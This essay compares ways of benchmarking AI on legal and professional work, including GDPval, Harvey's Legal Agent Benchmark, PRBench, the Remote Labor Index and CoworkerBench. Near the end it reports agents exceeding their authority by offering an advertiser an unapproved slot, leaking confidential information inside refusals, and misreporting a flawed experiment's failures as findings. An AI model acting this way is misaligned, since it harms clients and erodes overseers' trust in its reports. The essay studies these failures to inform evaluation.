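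For a brief in a case of first impression, the most relevant questions are the ten hypotheticals, which ask how the law applies to new facts. In one, someone promises $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then revokes the offer through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on hypotheticals, where it won 74% of its comparisons, as on questions about what a case or statute said, where it won 77%.

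But the professors who wrote the ten hypotheticals labelled eight of them as having a clear answer. Of all 40 questions, only ten were labelled as involving a vague legal standard or missing or conflicting authority, and those ten most resemble a case of first impression. Salinas and colleagues found no significant differences in the AI's advantage across the labels. This suggests that the advantage may extend to unsettled law, though ten questions is a small sample.

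The professors also agreed with one another more often than a shared preference for AI answers alone would explain. Salinas and colleagues take this as evidence that the professors were applying a common professional standard, which the argument for blind comparison depends on.

### Lawyers and AI tools drafting contracts

Drafting a contract is closer to what clients pay lawyers for than answering an office-hours question. In September 2025 the group LegalBenchmarks.ai published a study comparing lawyers with AI tools on contract drafting. The lawyers produced reliable drafts 56.7% of the time, and the best AI tool did so 73.3% of the time.

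The comparison is a little unfair to the lawyers, because it sets the best of several tools against lawyers as a group. The sample may also have been small. Both percentages are consistent with 30 drafts each, of which 17 from the lawyers and 22 from the tool were reliable, and chance could easily explain a gap like that.

The study assessed whether each draft was good enough rather than which of two was better, and more than four in ten of the lawyers' drafts fell short. A preference test would miss this. If an AI's contract and a lawyer's contract are both unusable, a grader who has to choose will still pick one, and the AI may be credited with a win.

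### Whether graders reward polish

Graders may choose whatever looks more professional, and GDPval's results by file type support this suspicion. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 48% on PowerPoint presentations, 46% on PDFs and 45% on Excel files, but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5's win rate on plain text was 22%. Patwardhan and colleagues themselves attribute much of Claude's lead to its formatting and slide layout.

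They also tried to raise GPT-5's win rate without changing the model. They gave it a long prompt, mostly about checking the layout of its files, and had another copy of GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts. The win rate rose by five percentage points, and the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared.

Defenders of the test can reply that the plain-text tasks come from different occupations than the other tasks, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, so they may be harder for AI for reasons unrelated to appearance. Presentation is also part of the job. If text runs off the edge of a consultant's slides, the work is unfinished, and a client would be right to prefer someone else's.

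This reply is less convincing for briefs. Courts prescribe much of a brief's format, so layout should rarely separate two competent briefs, and nearly everything that matters is in the text. An average that includes slides and spreadsheets is a poor measure of how well AI writes briefs, and the low plain-text scores of 2025 are more relevant than the headline score. OpenAI's April 2026 table gives only an overall score, so it does not show how much the text improved.

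Fluent prose could mislead graders as well. Salinas and colleagues tested for this in their study. They kept the AI answers to about the length of the professors' and standardised the typography. They then measured surface features of each answer, such as length, structure, tone and readability, and calculated how often the AI would have won if only those features mattered. Longer answers won more often, but answers that scored as easier to read won less often. The AI won more often than predicted overall, and the gap was largest in the comparisons where its surface features helped it least, so style explains only part of the preference.

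Blind graders can still prefer an answer that is convincing but wrong. A contracts professor will notice most mistakes in a hundred words about contract law. But the grader of a long brief has to look things up, and one who doesn't read the Texas statute on delivery robots could easily prefer the brief that misuses it. GDPval's experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task they had not seen before. That is plenty of time for a slide deck, but probably too little to check every authority cited in an appeal brief.

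### From office hours to an appeal

Salinas and colleagues asked the law professors to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research. When the professors wrote sample answers earlier in the study, the researchers suggested they imagine a long line of students and an important faculty meeting to get to. These conditions resemble office hours, but a lawyer normally has weeks to write a brief. The time limit also handicaps a person much more than a machine, so it may explain some of the AI's advantage.

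GDPval is better evidence on longer work, and it gives some reason for caution. In the 2025 results, the models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Most briefs would be among the longer tasks. Overall scores have risen so much since then that the decline may have flattened, but the 2026 averages aren't enough to confirm this.

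GDPval's tasks are also unusually clearly defined. Graders considered 89% of the public ones well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. OpenAI acknowledges that the test does not cover revising a brief after a client's feedback, or talking to the client first and deciding whether a brief is the right step.

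However, blind comparison doesn't require short or tidy tasks. A tester could give a lawyer and an AI the same messy file and the same difficult client for a month, then show both briefs to a panel of appellate specialists. The obstacle is the time experts would need to judge them. If an expert needs more than an hour to compare two deliverables that each represent a day's work, comparing two briefs and checking them against a full court record could take days.

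### Rare disasters

A win rate gives a slight preference the same weight as a serious error. Suppose an AI writes 100 briefs, of which 95 are slightly better than a lawyer's, and cites an invented case in each of the other five. Its win rate would be 95%, or higher if the graders missed some of the invented cases. Few clients would accept a one-in-twenty chance of a fabricated citation to get a slightly better brief.

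Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's. The experts most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category for dangerously wrong work such as a mistaken diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of its comparisons, so at most about 2% of its output was catastrophic. At that rate, a firm that used 50 such deliverables a year could expect about one to be catastrophic.

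Later models may well be safer, but their higher win rates do not prove it. A model could raise its win rate from 39% to 85% by turning mediocre work into good work and still produce as many disasters as before.

Professionals cause disasters too, and a fair test has to count them. Patwardhan and colleagues had experts rate the severity of GPT-5's failures but not the professionals'. Salinas and colleagues let graders flag harmful answers from both the professors and the AI. The graders flagged the professors' answers more than three times as often as the AI's. The rate for individual professors started at 1%, but a student who avoided AI to be safe could have ended up with a professor whose answers were flagged almost 40% of the time. In that study at least, the AI's higher average did not come with more frequent harm. A harmful answer in office hours is much easier to correct than a false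 statement to a court.

Another reply is that a professional can check the AI's work before anyone relies on it. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time this would save if an expert reviewed each deliverable and redid the task whenever the AI's version was not good enough. A task takes an expert 404 minutes on average, and a review takes 109. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expert would redo 61% of the tasks, averaging 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 355 minutes per task, plus a few minutes for the model to run. The expert would be only about 1.1 times as fast as when working alone, although GPT-5 by itself was 90 times as fast. By the same formula, GPT-5.5's rate of 84.9%, counting ties as good enough, would make the expert about 2.3 times as fast.

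These savings depend on the reviewer catching the bad work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields can far exceed the value of the time saved.

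## The view that professional work must meet every requirement

Omissions are the hardest errors for a reviewer to catch. A clerk can catch an invented citation by looking it up, but to find out whether a memo has left out a risk, a reviewer has to read the documents the writer was supposed to read, which means redoing much of the job.

Suppose a client is about to buy a company whose contracts contain ten clauses that could damage the deal. The client's lawyer writes a memo that describes eight of them very well but omits the other two, and the client signs without knowing about them. If one of the omitted clauses lets the company's largest customer leave after the sale, the description of the other eight does little to help the client. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*, argue that such a report is materially incomplete, "not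 80% useful". The missed risk could change the economics of the deal, force the lawyers to redo the analysis, or surface after closing.

Clients pay professionals largely so that they don't have to check the work themselves. A memo that is right about 95% of the contracts leaves the client unsure about all of them, because the client can't tell which 5% are wrong. On this view, a test should measure how often the work is complete and correct, which a grader's preference between two pieces of work can't show.

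### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, applied this principle in its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), released in May 2026. LAB tests agents on more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas. An agent is an AI model that works through a job in many steps, here by opening and searching files and writing documents.

Harvey took real matters that practising lawyers had handled and divided them into tasks that a partner would give to an associate, a more junior lawyer. Each task has an instruction of about fifty words that describes what the partner needs but not how to produce it. The agent also receives a client file, which may contain emails, contracts, firm templates and a fair amount of irrelevant material. The tasks are closed-universe, meaning that the file holds everything the agent needs. The agent has to produce a document that a partner could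 review.

Experts wrote more than 75,000 criteria for the tasks, or about 60 per task. These include requirements for facts, conclusions, citations, recommendations, deadlines, dollar amounts and formatting. AI judges mark each criterion as a pass or a fail, and an agent gets credit for a task only if its work passes every one. Harvey calls this all-pass grading. Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, a separate leaderboard, counts only tasks that an agent completes on a single attempt, so an agent can't get credit there by succeeding once in many tries.

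### The Crestview task

In one task that Grupen and colleagues describe, a buyer is acquiring the fictional Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The partner is worried about change-of-control provisions, which are contract clauses that take effect when a company gets a new owner, for example by letting the other side cancel. The agent has to find these clauses, assess the risk to the deal, recommend next steps and draft a memo for the deal team and the board.

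Its source is a virtual data room, the collection of documents that a seller opens to a buyer. This one contains eight material contracts along with other papers, such as an annual report and a deferred compensation plan, and the agent has to work out which of those other papers matter.

Harvey planted nine legal issues in the file, and the rubric has 57 criteria, with four to nine for each issue. They cover the underlying facts, the severity of the problem, the money at stake and the recommended action. Some criteria are simple, such as whether the memo reports that the exclusive Pinnacle licence becomes non-exclusive after a change of control. An agent that opens the right contract and reads it carefully should pass that one.

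Other criteria require the agent to combine several documents. The memo has to add up the total financial exposure, put every consent and waiver the buyer needs on one timeline, and reconcile contracts that define "change of control" differently. An agent could read all eight contracts correctly and still fail these criteria. An agent that passes 56 criteria but leaves one consent off the timeline gets the same score as one that did no work.

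### First results and later versions

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported in late May that no model had completed 10% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 7.1%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 2.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash with 0.8%. Yet a month earlier, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had both come out ahead of professionals on GDPval. The grading rule explains much of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the tasks also differ.

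Two days later, Harvey (2026) announced 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, the first score above 10%. In July, Harvey reported 11.7% for Claude Opus 5. All these scores come from a held-out set of tasks that Harvey keeps private so developers cannot train on them.

Other organisations have run LAB differently. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 1,235 of the public tasks and reported an all-pass rate of 23.6%. Artificial Analysis uses 120 of Harvey's private tasks. The version it launched in July had one AI judge. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 came first with 14.2% and that 13 of the 28 models passed no tasks. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, has three AI judges and gives no credit for work that contains a material hallucination, even if it passes the whole rubric. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8%.

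Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the highest published score, an all-pass rate of 27.1% on 19 November in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). *HLAB-Vals-1.1* also uses Harvey's private tasks and averages the verdicts of two AI judges.

| Version | Tasks | Model | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, July 2026 | Private | Claude Opus 5 | 94.1% | 11.7% |
| Anthropic's own run | Public | Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 23.6% |
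| Artificial Analysis v1.0, July 2026 | Private | Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% |
| Artificial Analysis v1.1, latest | Private | Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 20.8% |
| Vals AI v1.1, November 2026 | Private | Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |

The last column can't be read as a trend, because a model's score depends on the version of the test. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scores 23.3% in Vals AI's version and 13.1% in the current one from Artificial Analysis. The hallucination rule is probably the main reason for the difference, because the judges found 0.62 material hallucinations per task in the model's work, but the two versions also use different judges and software.

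Comparisons within one version are safer. On the current Artificial Analysis leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scores 8.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scores 15.0%. But small gaps still mean little. In Vals AI's version, Gemini 4 Argon leads the next model by about two percentage points, or two or three tasks out of 120.

### Why 94% of the criteria can mean 12% of the tasks

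Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and safety, confirms both of Harvey's figures. On the private tasks, the model met 94.1% of the criteria on average and passed 11.7% of the tasks.

Suppose a rubric has *n* criteria and an agent passes each one independently with probability *p*. Its chance of passing all of them is *pⁿ*. At *p* = 0.941, the agent would pass two criteria 89% of the time and ten criteria 54% of the time. With 62 criteria, close to the average for a LAB rubric, it would pass them all only about 2% of the time.

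Opus 5 missed 5.9% of the criteria, which would be about 366 failures across 100 tasks with 62 criteria each. If those failures fell at random, only about two tasks would meet every criterion. In fact about 12 in 100 did, roughly five times as many, so the failures must cluster in some tasks. The other 88 tasks would average about four failures each.

Differences in rubric length explain part of this. Anthropic reports that rubrics in the public set have between 23 and 194 criteria, with a median of 56. An agent with *p* = 0.941 would pass a 23-criterion task about 25% of the time. A realistic mixture of lengths might raise the overall prediction to around 5%.

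The way Harvey writes its rubrics probably explains some of the rest. In the Crestview task, an agent that overlooks one contract could fail all the criteria for the related issue. If the agent failed criteria only by missing whole issues, and it caught each of the nine issues 94.1% of the time, it would pass about 58% (0.941⁹) of such tasks. The actual rate is between 2% and 58%, so the failures are probably a mixture of missed issues and isolated slips. Some client files are presumably also harder than others.

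Anthropic's own run suggests that neither number is a fixed property of the model. Opus 5's criterion pass rate was slightly lower on the public tasks than on the private ones, yet its all-pass rate was twice as high. Anthropic repeated the run five times with little variation, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The tasks, the tools and the judging all differed, and all-pass grading can turn a small difference in strictness into a large difference in score.

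The same arithmetic also affects forecasts. With 62 independent criteria, raising the criterion pass rate from 94.1% to 99% would raise the all-pass rate from 2% to 54%, and raising it to 99.9% would bring the all-pass rate to 94%. Anyone who tracked only the all-pass rate would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. A low all-pass rate is therefore weak evidence that AI is years away from finishing such work. It also isn't evidence that the jump is near, because the last few criteria may need the most judgment.

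### GDPx and the trouble with zero

In early November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. Fourteen specialist partners helped make the tasks. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0% overall. Kan and colleagues report that "basically every model scores exactly 0" on the finance and legal tasks.

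By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had raised the top overall score to 19.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the legal and finance tasks are graded pass or fail by default, so a model gets no credit for partly completing a task.

A score of zero on these tasks is weaker evidence about lawyers' work than it seems. Kan and colleagues wanted a benchmark that left the best models plenty of room to improve, and they discuss how much expertise it takes to write a task that those models solve less than 20% of the time. Current AI will score poorly on tasks selected for being beyond it. Those tasks may also be beyond most lawyers, or they may be routine for a specialist, and we can't tell which from the AI scores alone.

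Binary grading also can't distinguish between models that fail by different amounts. If one model meets 40% of the requirements and another meets 90%, both score zero, though any law firm would rather start from the second model's draft. Kan and colleagues therefore published another leaderboard that gives partial credit in law and finance "to get more signal". It also leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where models' safety filters sometimes block the work. Partial credit shows differences between models and progress over time, but it doesn't change how many tasks they finish. It helps a buyer choose between models, but a client who wants to send out the work unread still needs the binary scores.

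### Giving the criteria different weights

The argument about eight risks out of ten depends on the risks being material. LAB's rubrics go well beyond material risks to include severity ratings and formatting choices. If the rubric covers both errors, all-pass grading gives zero to a memo that misplaces a heading, which a partner would send back for a two-minute correction, and to one that misses a clause that would end the deal.

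The data and testing company Scale AI takes a different approach in its Professional Reasoning Benchmark, or PRBench. It has 1,100 questions, 500 of them legal, from 182 professionals in law and finance. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria weighted from −10 to +10, so good points add to the score and harmful or incorrect advice reduces it. An AI judge applies the criteria, and the final score is between 0 and 1.

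An invented rubric for a deal memo shows how the weights work. It gives 10 points for identifying the clause that lets the largest customer leave, 8 for explaining how to get that customer's consent and 2 for a clear summary. It subtracts 10 for telling the client that nobody's consent is necessary. A memo that lacks only the summary scores 18 out of 20, or 90%. A memo that earns all 20 points but elsewhere gives the wrong advice about consent scores 10, or 50%. Both memos would fail under all-pass grading.

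The weights make the scores more sensible, but they do not fully answer Grupen and colleagues. In a rubric with thirty criteria worth 10 points each, a memo that misses only the fatal clause would still score 97%. Combining the two methods would be better. Any error on a short list of fatal ones could fail the work outright, with partial credit for everything else. Artificial Analysis has moved some way towards this, since it gives no credit after a material hallucination and publishes how often a model's work missed no more than one or two criteria. LAB's rubrics could support such a method if lawyers marked which criteria are material.

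The top PRBench score is currently about 61 out of 100, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. GPT-6.2 Astra is near the top of the Artificial Analysis legal leaderboard but scores only 43 on PRBench, below the much older GPT-5 at 49. PRBench tests professional advice given in a conversation rather than documents built from a client's file, so the grading isn't the only reason the rankings differ. Still, a model's rank among legal tools evidently depends a good deal on which test a buyer consults.

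### How often would lawyers pass?

Nobody appears to have published a human baseline for LAB or for the legal tasks in GDPx, which is the most serious gap in the case for all-pass grading. Without one, we can't tell whether an 11.7% pass rate is below, equal to or above what a good associate would score on the same files.

The formula *pⁿ* applies to people as well. A lawyer with a 97% chance of meeting each of 62 independent criteria would meet all of them on only about 15% of tasks. Her mistakes would probably cluster too, which would raise that figure somewhat, but she could easily be excellent at her job and still fail most of LAB.

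Some other tests suggest that lawyers would miss many requirements. Many of the lawyers' contracts in the LegalBenchmarks.ai study were unreliable. New Market Pitch's *Is Harvey better than a lawyer today?* cites a benchmark on which Harvey's software scored 24.7 points higher than lawyers at answering questions about documents. If the maximum was 100, the lawyers scored at most about 75. But they scored 14.7 points higher than Harvey at redlining (marking proposed changes on a contract), so the comparison depends heavily on the task.

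Thomson Reuters (2026), another vendor, had experienced attorneys compare the output of its CoCounsel Legal system with expert-written reference answers on 50 tasks. The attorneys judged the AI's response stronger on nearly 40% of them. This suggests that experts' reference answers often have room for improvement, but the company was reporting on its own product, and the attorneys' preferences do not show how many of the experts' answers were complete.

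Faults in the test would lower a lawyer's score as well. Vals AI notes that Harvey has removed 17 unsolvable criteria from the private set. If each had been in a different task, a perfect lawyer would have failed 17 tasks out of 120, or 14%. If an automated grader wrongly marked one in a hundred sound criteria as unmet, a flawless memo graded on 62 criteria would pass only 54% of the time.

Defenders of all-pass grading can fairly point out that clients do not receive an associate's first draft. Grupen and colleagues compare LAB's rubrics to the scrutiny that partners and clients give to finished work. A firm reaches a high standard because someone else reads the draft, notices what is missing and sends it back. On this view, an AI working alone should be compared with the reviewed memo, which might pass much more often than the associate's draft.

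But if the partner's review counts for the humans, the AI should have a reviewer too, either a partner or another AI. In the May results, agents that checked and then revised their drafts had all-pass rates 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while agents that drafted without later review did 1.2 points worse. These are correlations, and better agents may just check more often. Still, a difference of that size matters when every model is below 10%.

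A useful baseline would therefore report two human scores, one for associates working alone and one for work that a partner has reviewed, using the same rubrics and graders as for the AI. This need not be very expensive. Thomson Reuters estimated that each of its own tasks would take a lawyer about six hours. If Harvey's tasks take as long, one associate would need 720 hours, or about 18 working weeks, to attempt all 120 private tasks, not counting review.

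### Harvey's interest in the result

Harvey could afford this, since it was recently valued at $11 billion, according to LawSites, a publication on legal technology. Bob Ambrogi, the lawyer and journalist who writes the site, points out that Harvey's own team decided what counts as good legal work, in consultation with research partners. He doesn't think this makes LAB unreliable, but he wants lawyers to keep it in mind. The partners Harvey credits include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models LAB ranks.

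Harvey's commercial interests go beyond making AI look good. The company spent years building its product on models from several developers, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. From LAB's first results, Grupen and colleagues concluded that "no single model is a silver bullet" and that the strongest legal systems would combine several. Low scores for individual models help to sell a product built on several. Harvey has since introduced its own legal model, Tenet, so it now also competes with the developers whose models it tests.

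Vals AI and Artificial Analysis have also found low all-pass rates, so it is unlikely that Harvey distorted the scores. Their runs are a less independent check on the standard, because both use Harvey's private tasks and rubrics. A law firm or bar association with no commercial interest in the outcome could test the standard by writing its own rubrics for the same files and checking whether the results are similar.

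### From a risk memo to a brief

Litigation is the part of LAB closest to writing a brief. In Vals AI's version, Gemini 4 Argon passed 96.2% of the litigation criteria, almost exactly its average for all fields. But the agents had no internet access and did not have to look beyond the file for legal authority, which is a large part of the work in an appeal.

All-pass grading also suits a risk memo better than a brief, because omitting a real risk makes a memo worse, while a brief is often better without its weakest argument. The company's lawyers in the delivery-robot case might drop *McBoyle v. United States*, the decision about a stolen airplane, to keep the judge's attention on the purpose of the park rule. Other good lawyers would keep it. A rubric that required the case would fail a brief that many judges might find more persuasive, and a longer rubric would penalize more choices of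 this kind.

Every brief must contain the parts that the court's rules prescribe, describe the record accurately and cite real authorities that support what it says. An appeals lawyer would expect a colleague to meet all of these requirements every time, and it seems fair to hold an AI to them without partial credit. The choice and strength of the arguments need to be graded differently.

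## The view that only whole jobs count

Each task in Harvey's benchmark gives the agent a clearly framed question and a file containing everything it needs. Clients seldom provide both. Suppose the delivery-robot company tells a lawyer it wants to appeal its fine. Before writing anything, she has to find out whether the company raised the lack of fair warning in the lower court, because appeals courts generally won't hear new arguments. She also has to ask what the company wants. If it cares more about running robots in every park in the city than about one fine, it might do better to ask the council for an exception, which wouldn't require a brief.

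Suppose the lawyer does write a brief. A partner sends back her first draft with comments, and she should not need the same comments next time. When the city's lawyer rings about a settlement, she has to know what she may reveal and what only the client can decide. Finally, she signs the brief, and the court can penalise her for misstating the law in it.

On this view, clients pay a professional for all of this. A test that supplies a fully defined assignment leaves most of it out, because somebody else has already worked out what the task is, gathered the facts and agreed to take responsibility for the result. An AI could score very well on such a test and still be far from able to replace the lawyer.

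### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which covers much more of the job. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and does not reveal it in advance. In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

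Ng's test, like Turing's, lets the judge choose what to ask, but the AI doesn't have to pass as human. He recalls that the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran the original Turing test, ended up rewarding programs that imitated human typing errors. He also objects to benchmarks with a fixed set of tasks, because developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly. Marcus and Brundage, by contrast, published their list so that neither of them could change the tasks later. Ng's judge can change the tasks, so a sceptical judge could always design a harder week.

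A judge could build the test around the robot appeal. On the first day, the subject interviews the client over Zoom, and the client describes the lower-court arguments only if asked. On the second day, a partner marks up the subject's draft. On the third, a scooter company calls with a similar problem, and the judge checks whether the subject repeats the mistakes the partner corrected. A single brief, however good, can't show whether the subject learns, because the judge has to compare work from before and after the corrections.

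Ng doesn't estimate the cost, but most of it would be for people's time. Suppose each session lasts three eight-hour days, one lawyer plays both the client and the partner throughout, and the tester wants 20 sessions with an AI and 20 with human lawyers. The lawyer playing those roles would work 960 hours, and the lawyers being tested would work another 480. At an assumed $150 an hour, that comes to $216,000 for one occupation, not including the work of designing the sessions and grading the results. Testing each additional model would add $72,000. The tester would also need new material whenever developers had seen the old material.

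The test needs its human sessions because, as with Harvey's benchmark, a low score for AI means little without a human baseline. Ng would welcome a competition that every AI failed, because he thinks it would reduce the hype about AGI. He does not specify how many different jobs an AI has to do or how skilled the human should be.

### The Remote Labor Index

A cheaper approach is to collect jobs that clients have already paid for. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI collected 240 freelance projects, ranging from architecture and animation to data analysis and web apps. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, each project comes with the client's instructions, the input files and the work that a freelancer from the platform Upwork delivered. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost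 $200.

Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether it satisfies the instructions at least as well, "such that it would be accepted by a reasonable client". The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but nearly every project failed when the index began, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time.

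In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. GPT-5 automated four. Much of the work was amateurish, and about a third of the failures involved missing or truncated files.

Scores have since risen fast. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the new model at 41.3%, compared with 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Better models explain only part of the rise. Agents in the first round could spend at most $30 on each project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second agent to criticise its work before submission.

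The Remote Labor Index and GDPval both report how often the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's, but GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval in April and 6.3% on the index in July. The index's projects must explain a good deal of this gap, because many involve video, sound or three-dimensional models, where agents are still weak. Evaluators on the index also know which work is the AI's. All-or-nothing rubrics can't explain the gap, since neither test uses them for its headline score.

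One project asked for a redesigned engagement ring, with a 3D model and photorealistic images. Fable 5's version looked good until evaluators noticed its crude prongs. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was untextured and misshapen. A client would have had to open the model to discover this. Flaws like these are why human evaluators are still necessary. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched human results on older models, but it put GPT-5.5's rate at 17.9%, nearly three times too high.

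Agents did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, so length alone doesn't seem to explain why whole projects are hard for AI. The agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

This index should not fully satisfy someone who believes that only whole jobs count. It tests whole commissions, but a job also includes winning the commission, clarifying it and dealing with complaints. The index leaves out work that requires direct contact with a client, so the agent can't ask what the client meant, and nobody returns a draft with comments. It's also weak evidence about lawyers, because so much of the work is visual and because the professionals charge little, about $22 an hour when the average price is divided by the average time.

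### Noticing that a fact is missing

A tester can also measure one neglected part of the job by itself. Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, did this for legal questions with SG-LegalClarify, a benchmark described in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026).

Lawyers qualified in Singapore law wrote 1,100 questions and deliberately left one or more necessary facts out of 760 of them. Sehwag gives the example of a driver caught speeding on an expressway who asks an AI what the penalty will be. The answer depends on the type of vehicle, its speed and the driver's existing demerit points. Each incomplete question also has a complete version, which brings the total to 1,860 scenarios. The model can ask a simulated user questions before it answers.

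Across 19 models working without web search, about 39% of the incomplete scenarios got no clarifying question. On average, the models asked about only 39% of the missing facts that the lawyers considered relevant. They also asked unnecessary questions in about 28% of the complete scenarios. Together, these rates mean that nothing was missing in roughly four in ten of the scenarios where a model asked a question. The models could therefore tell incomplete scenarios from complete ones to some extent, but not well. A client might forgive an unnecessary question more easily than a missed one, because the driver who gets a confident answer about the wrong vehicle has no way of knowing that anything is wrong.

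These are averages, so the best model may be much better than the typical one. Sehwag also gives no scores for lawyers, and they surely forget to ask some questions too.

When a model with web search asked about every missing fact, it still reached the correct legal conclusion in only 55.6% of trials. It reached a wrong one in 32.1% and none in the rest. Even with search, the models met only 56.5% of the criteria on recalling the right rule. Much of the problem was therefore failure to recall Singapore law, which a test with complete facts would also have caught. This counts somewhat against the whole-job view, at least in its stronger versions, because it suggests that such tests are still hard enough to be informative.

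*DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultations under Chinese and American law, provides better support. It scores a model's questions separately from the memo it writes afterwards. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 mentioned 77% of the relevant facts in its memos but scored only 36% on asking the follow-up and verification questions the case required. A grader who saw only the memo could easily have missed how poor the interview was.

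### Why a task is not a job

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known version of the general argument in 2023, after GPT-4 passed the bar exam. They pointed out that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions. Professional exams concentrate on subject knowledge and neglect practical skills, which are harder to test. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a machine could replace the people who normally take the exam.

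AI has since moved from answering exam questions to producing reports, contracts and spreadsheets, so the argument has changed too. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) accept that models now approach or beat professionals on technical tasks. They quote the economist Luis Garicano, who wrote that "the task is not the job", meaning that a firm hires someone to do a bundle of tasks. They call work technically difficult if it is hard even for someone who has the goal, the inputs and the authority to act. They call it organizationally difficult if the trouble comes from other people, who may hold the information, disagree about the aim or have to approve the next step.

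The research group Epoch AI tried to measure the same gap using its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee, but they would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a limit on the length of the tested models' output, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the tested models, whereas an experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup first.

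Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the newest models did no better by this standard in November, with none of six models meeting it. But Epoch had earlier removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. If testers remove every task that AI masters, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready. The removed task is also evidence that AI can take over a job piece by piece, which the slogan about tasks and jobs tends to obscure.

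### A simulated day at the office

Barres and colleagues come closest to running Ng's test on a large scale. In CoworkerBench, an agent spends a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, with mail, chat, a calendar and a folder of background material. Other AI models play its colleagues, who have their own goals and authority. The 100 tasks are technically easy. Code controls when the colleagues act and discards any run in which the planned events did not happen. This makes different agents' workdays reasonably comparable, which a human judge improvising for three days could not guarantee.

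In one task the agent acts as a television programming director, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra updated the listings and told everyone who needed to know. In two of three attempts, it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not approved. In one of those attempts it tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

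Astra, the best agent tested, completed 84.0% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50.0% in all three. Across all models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks, 69.7% of the organizational checks, and 61.3% of the organizational checks on discretion and fairness. Giving a model more time to reason reduced its failures to take required actions by 30%, but its failures to show restraint by only 10%.

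The results on confidential information should especially worry law firms. A model's score on a broad index of AI capability correlated strongly with its performance on the other checks (0.87) but only weakly with whether it kept information confidential (0.30). Often an agent refused to share a secret but revealed it in the wording of the refusal. The finding is based on only 36 checks, so it could change with a larger sample.

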